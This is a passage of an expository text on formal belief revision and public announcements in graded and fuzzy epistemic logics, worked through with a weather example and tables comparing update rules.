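Under Spohn's rule, a second report makes no difference, which is right if that report merely repeats the first. Under Shenoy's rule, the two reports add up, which is right if they are independent. Ann cannot tell from either rule whether the second report repeats the first or is independent of it.

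Huber also offers a general argument for these rules. Suppose we measure how firmly an agent disbelieves A by the number of independent, minimally reliable sources needed to end the disbelief. Huber proves that the agent's beliefs will always be consistent and closed under logical consequence if and only if these numbers form a ranking function and change by the rule that fits the new information. Beliefs based on a plausibility order also stay consistent and closed after a radical upgrade, so this result is not an argument for numbers over orders. The better reason for using numbers is that they allow intermediate results, such as the tie between hail and dry weather.

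Jonathan Weisberg has pointed out a weakness in both Spohn's and Jeffrey's rules. If two statements are independent before an agent accepts one of them, they remain independent afterwards. Suppose Ann hears a faint drumming and so accepts that it is not dry. She had regarded the weather as independent of whether her neighbour was playing a recording of rain. If she now learns that the neighbour is playing one, her belief that it is not dry should weaken, but under these rules it stays as firm as before. We can avoid this by including the drumming among the facts and letting Ann learn that she hears it. We then have to specify how likely or plausible the drumming is with and without a recording, which is much more than the statement and degree of firmness that the rules require.

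### Events that agents observe differently

Not all news is public. A friend might phone Ben to tell him that it is raining while Ann suspects nothing. Aucher models such cases with a second structure, made up of possible events instead of worlds. It contains

- for each agent, a division of the events into cells that the agent cannot tell apart;
- for each agent, a rank for every event, with at least one event of rank 0 in each cell;
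- for each event, a precondition, which has to be true in a world for the event to happen there.

After the event, the new worlds are all the pairs (w, e) in which w meets the precondition of e. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart if the agent could tell apart neither the worlds nor the events. The new rank of (w, e) for an agent is

rank of w + rank of e − rank of e's precondition in the agent's cell at w.

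Any result above the highest rank M becomes M.

Suppose that either a friend calls Ben and truthfully tells him that it is raining, or nobody calls. Ben can tell these two events apart, but Ann cannot. She gives "no call" rank 0 and the call rank 2.

| New world | Ann's new rank | Does Ben know that it is raining? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no call | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | no |
| Rain, no call | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | no |
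| Rain, call | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 | yes |
| Hail, no call | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 | no |

If the friend did call, Ben now knows that it is raining, while Ann believes to degree 1 that he does not. If the call had a higher rank, Ann would suspect it less and hold her false belief about Ben more firmly.

Spohn's rule is a special case. We take one event with the precondition "not dry" and rank 0, and another with the precondition "dry" and rank 2, and suppose Ann cannot tell which has happened. The formula then gives rain rank 0, hail rank 2 and dry weather rank 2, as before.

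The subtraction in the formula makes this work, but when an event is private, it can make a fact more plausible to an agent who has heard nothing about it. Suppose the friend might instead have told Ben that it is hailing, and Ann gives this call rank 2 as well. The world with hail and this call then has rank 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so hail has moved from rank 3 to rank 2 for Ann, although she has heard nothing. To prevent this, we could give the call about hail rank 5, so that its rank already includes the implausibility of hail. But an agent may find hail more plausible in one cell than in another, and each event has only one rank per agent. Aucher concedes that the plausibility of an event can depend on the world, but leaves this out to keep the system manageable.

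Product updates also exist for probabilities, and *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (2016) studies their algebraic form. If we multiply the probability of each world by the probability of the event in that world, a call about hail automatically gets a low probability because hail is improbable.

### What it means to announce a vague statement

If someone announces that the weather is rough, which has the values 0, 0.4 and 0.9 at the dry, rain and hail worlds, it is unclear which worlds to delete. For a two-valued statement φ, we can describe a truthful announcement in three ways:

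- it cuts the agents' links to worlds where φ is false;
- it deletes the worlds where φ is not wholly true;
- it deletes the worlds where φ is less true than it actually is.

All three descriptions have the same effect on what agents know in the actual world. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) uses the first because it lets us still evaluate formulas in worlds that the announcement has ruled out. Pischke's *A Note on Public Announcements in Standard Gödel Modal Logic* shows that the three descriptions lead to different operators once statements have degrees of truth. His earlier paper, *On Fuzzyfied Public Announcement Operators in Gödel-Dummett Logic* (2017), considers announcements about a statement's value, such as "the value of φ is above 0.3".

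The next table applies these readings to "the weather is rough" when it is raining. At first, Ann considers all three worlds fully plausible.

| Reading of the announcement | How open dry, rain and hail are to Ann | ◇_Ann rain | ◇_Ann hail | □_Ann rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower the accessibility degrees | 0, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Keep worlds where it is wholly true | not possible, since no world qualifies | | | |
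| Keep worlds where its value is at least 0.4 | rain and hail fully open | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Keep worlds where it is at least as true as now | rain and hail fully open | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

On the first reading, the new degree to which a world is open is the lower of its old degree and the value of φ at that world. Hail becomes more plausible than rain for Ann, so this kind of announcement creates gradation for two-valued statements. However, the gradation comes from how well "rough" describes each kind of weather, not from any opinion of Ann's. She also comes to know to degree 1 that the weather is rough, although it is rough only to degree 0.4.

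The law that agents know only what is true therefore fails in the new model. However, [φ](□_a ψ → ψ), where [φ] stands for this kind of announcement, is valid if every world was fully accessible from itself beforehand. The formula [φ]χ has the same value as φ → χ, with χ evaluated after the announcement, so it is fully true whenever χ is at least as true as φ was. If ψ is at least as true as φ was, then so is □_a ψ → ψ. If ψ is less true than φ was, the actual world is still accessible enough from itself that □_a ψ cannot be truer than ψ.

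Benevides, Madeira and Martins (2022) develop the same idea for several agents in *Graded epistemic logic with public announcement*. After an announcement, each new accessibility degree depends on the old degree and on the truth of the announcement in the target world. They prove that all the axioms of two-valued epistemic logic with public announcements are sound for their logic. Pischke proves that adding the usual reduction axioms to Gödel modal logic gives a complete system for formulas with □ but without ◇ or ~.

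Announcing full truth, by contrast, makes the basic Gödel language more expressive. If [φ]₁ stands for this kind of announcement, ¬[φ]₁⊥ has the value 1 when φ is wholly true and 0 otherwise, so it defines △φ. Pischke knew of no complete axioms for a language with □ and △ alone. Once names for all the rational truth values are added, the logic has complete axioms, which build on a result by Amanda Vidal. These names can also be used to define threshold announcements, for which the 2017 paper had only a conditional completeness proof.

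Full-truth announcements suit the epistemic Gödel logic of Bílková and colleagues well, because it already contains △ and its cells stay crisp when worlds are deleted. The reduction axioms carry over with △φ in place of φ, and the involutive negation needs only one additional axiom: [φ]₁~ψ ↔ (△φ → ~[φ]₁ψ). We can therefore remove the announcements from a formula and test the result with Bílková and colleagues' tableaux.

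On the last reading in the table, the effect depends on the actual weather. If it is hailing, announcing "the weather is rough" leaves only the hail world, so Ann learns that it is hailing. The usual reduction axiom for knowledge then fails. At the hail world, [rough]□_Ann hail has the value 1, but rough → □_Ann[rough]hail has the value 0, because the same announcement in the rain world would not have ruled out rain. Pischke leaves open whether this operator makes the language more expressive. This reading is doubtful as an account of communication, since people who hear that the weather is rough do not learn exactly how rough it has to be. A threshold is easier to defend if the context makes clear what counts as rough.

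Dastgheib and Farahani (2023), in *Doxastic Łukasiewicz Logic with Public Announcement*, use thresholds in Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, where the value of φ → ψ falls in proportion to how far the value of φ exceeds that of ψ. Announcing that φ has a value of at least g deletes the worlds where its value is below g. They apply this rule to a version of the muddy children puzzle in which children can be muddy to different degrees.

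Their paper also claims completeness, but the axioms for the underlying logic of belief are too weak. The statement "Either p has at least the value ½ or it does not" is wholly true in every model, but it does not follow from the axioms. All the axioms and rules would still hold if "φ has at least the value g" had the same value as φ, and the statement would then have only the value ½ when p does. The proof does not cover such cases because it builds models in which basic statements have only the values 0 and 1. There is a complete system with announcements for Łukasiewicz logics with finitely many truth values.

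### Changing one's mind again

Ann may later find out that the report of wet weather was wrong. Whether she can return to her old degrees depends on how she updated them when she received the report.

| Rule | Can later information restore the old degrees? | Scale needed | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting worlds from an order | no | order | reduction axioms (Demey) |
| Radical upgrade | not always | order | reduction axioms (Demey) |
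| Spohn's rule and ranked events | yes, if no rank reaches infinity or the maximum | distances | complete system (Aucher) |
| Jeffrey's rule | yes, if no probability becomes 0 | ratios | none needed for the rule itself |
| Lowering accessibility in Gödel logic | no | one order for truth and accessibility | complete for □ (Pischke) |
| Announcing full truth or a threshold in Gödel logic | no | order, with named values for thresholds | complete with △ and named values (Pischke) |
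| Keeping worlds at least as true as the actual one | no | order | usual axiom for □ fails (Pischke) |

Radical upgrade can lose information even though it deletes no possibilities. Suppose Ann's order is dry, rain, hail and Cara's is rain, dry, hail. After an upgrade with "it is not dry", both have the order rain, hail, dry. A second upgrade with "it is dry" gives both of them dry, rain, hail. This restores Ann's order but not Cara's, and no rule that depends only on the current order could restore both.

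Spohn's rule avoids this by preserving the distances within each group of worlds. After accepting "it is not dry" with firmness 2, Ann has the ranks 2, 0 and 2 for dry, rain and hail. If she then accepts "it is dry" with firmness 1, her ranks return to 0, 1 and 3. An update by Jeffrey's rule can likewise be undone by returning the probability of "not dry" to 0.30.

As we saw, agents with the same order can end up with different orders after accepting the same report, but only when their trust is partial. If Ann becomes certain of A, whether she then finds B more plausible than C depends only on how she compared "A and B" with "A and C" before. This holds for probabilities, ranks and orders.

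Aucher's highest rank, M, can erase some information about the distances between ranks. Suppose M is 3 and Ann gives dry weather rank 0, rain rank 1 and hail rank 3. If she accepts "it is dry" with firmness 2, rain moves to 2, and hail should move to 4 but stops at 3. If she later learns for certain that it is not dry, hail gets rank 1 instead of 2, so her belief that it is not hailing is weaker than it would have been without the earlier report.
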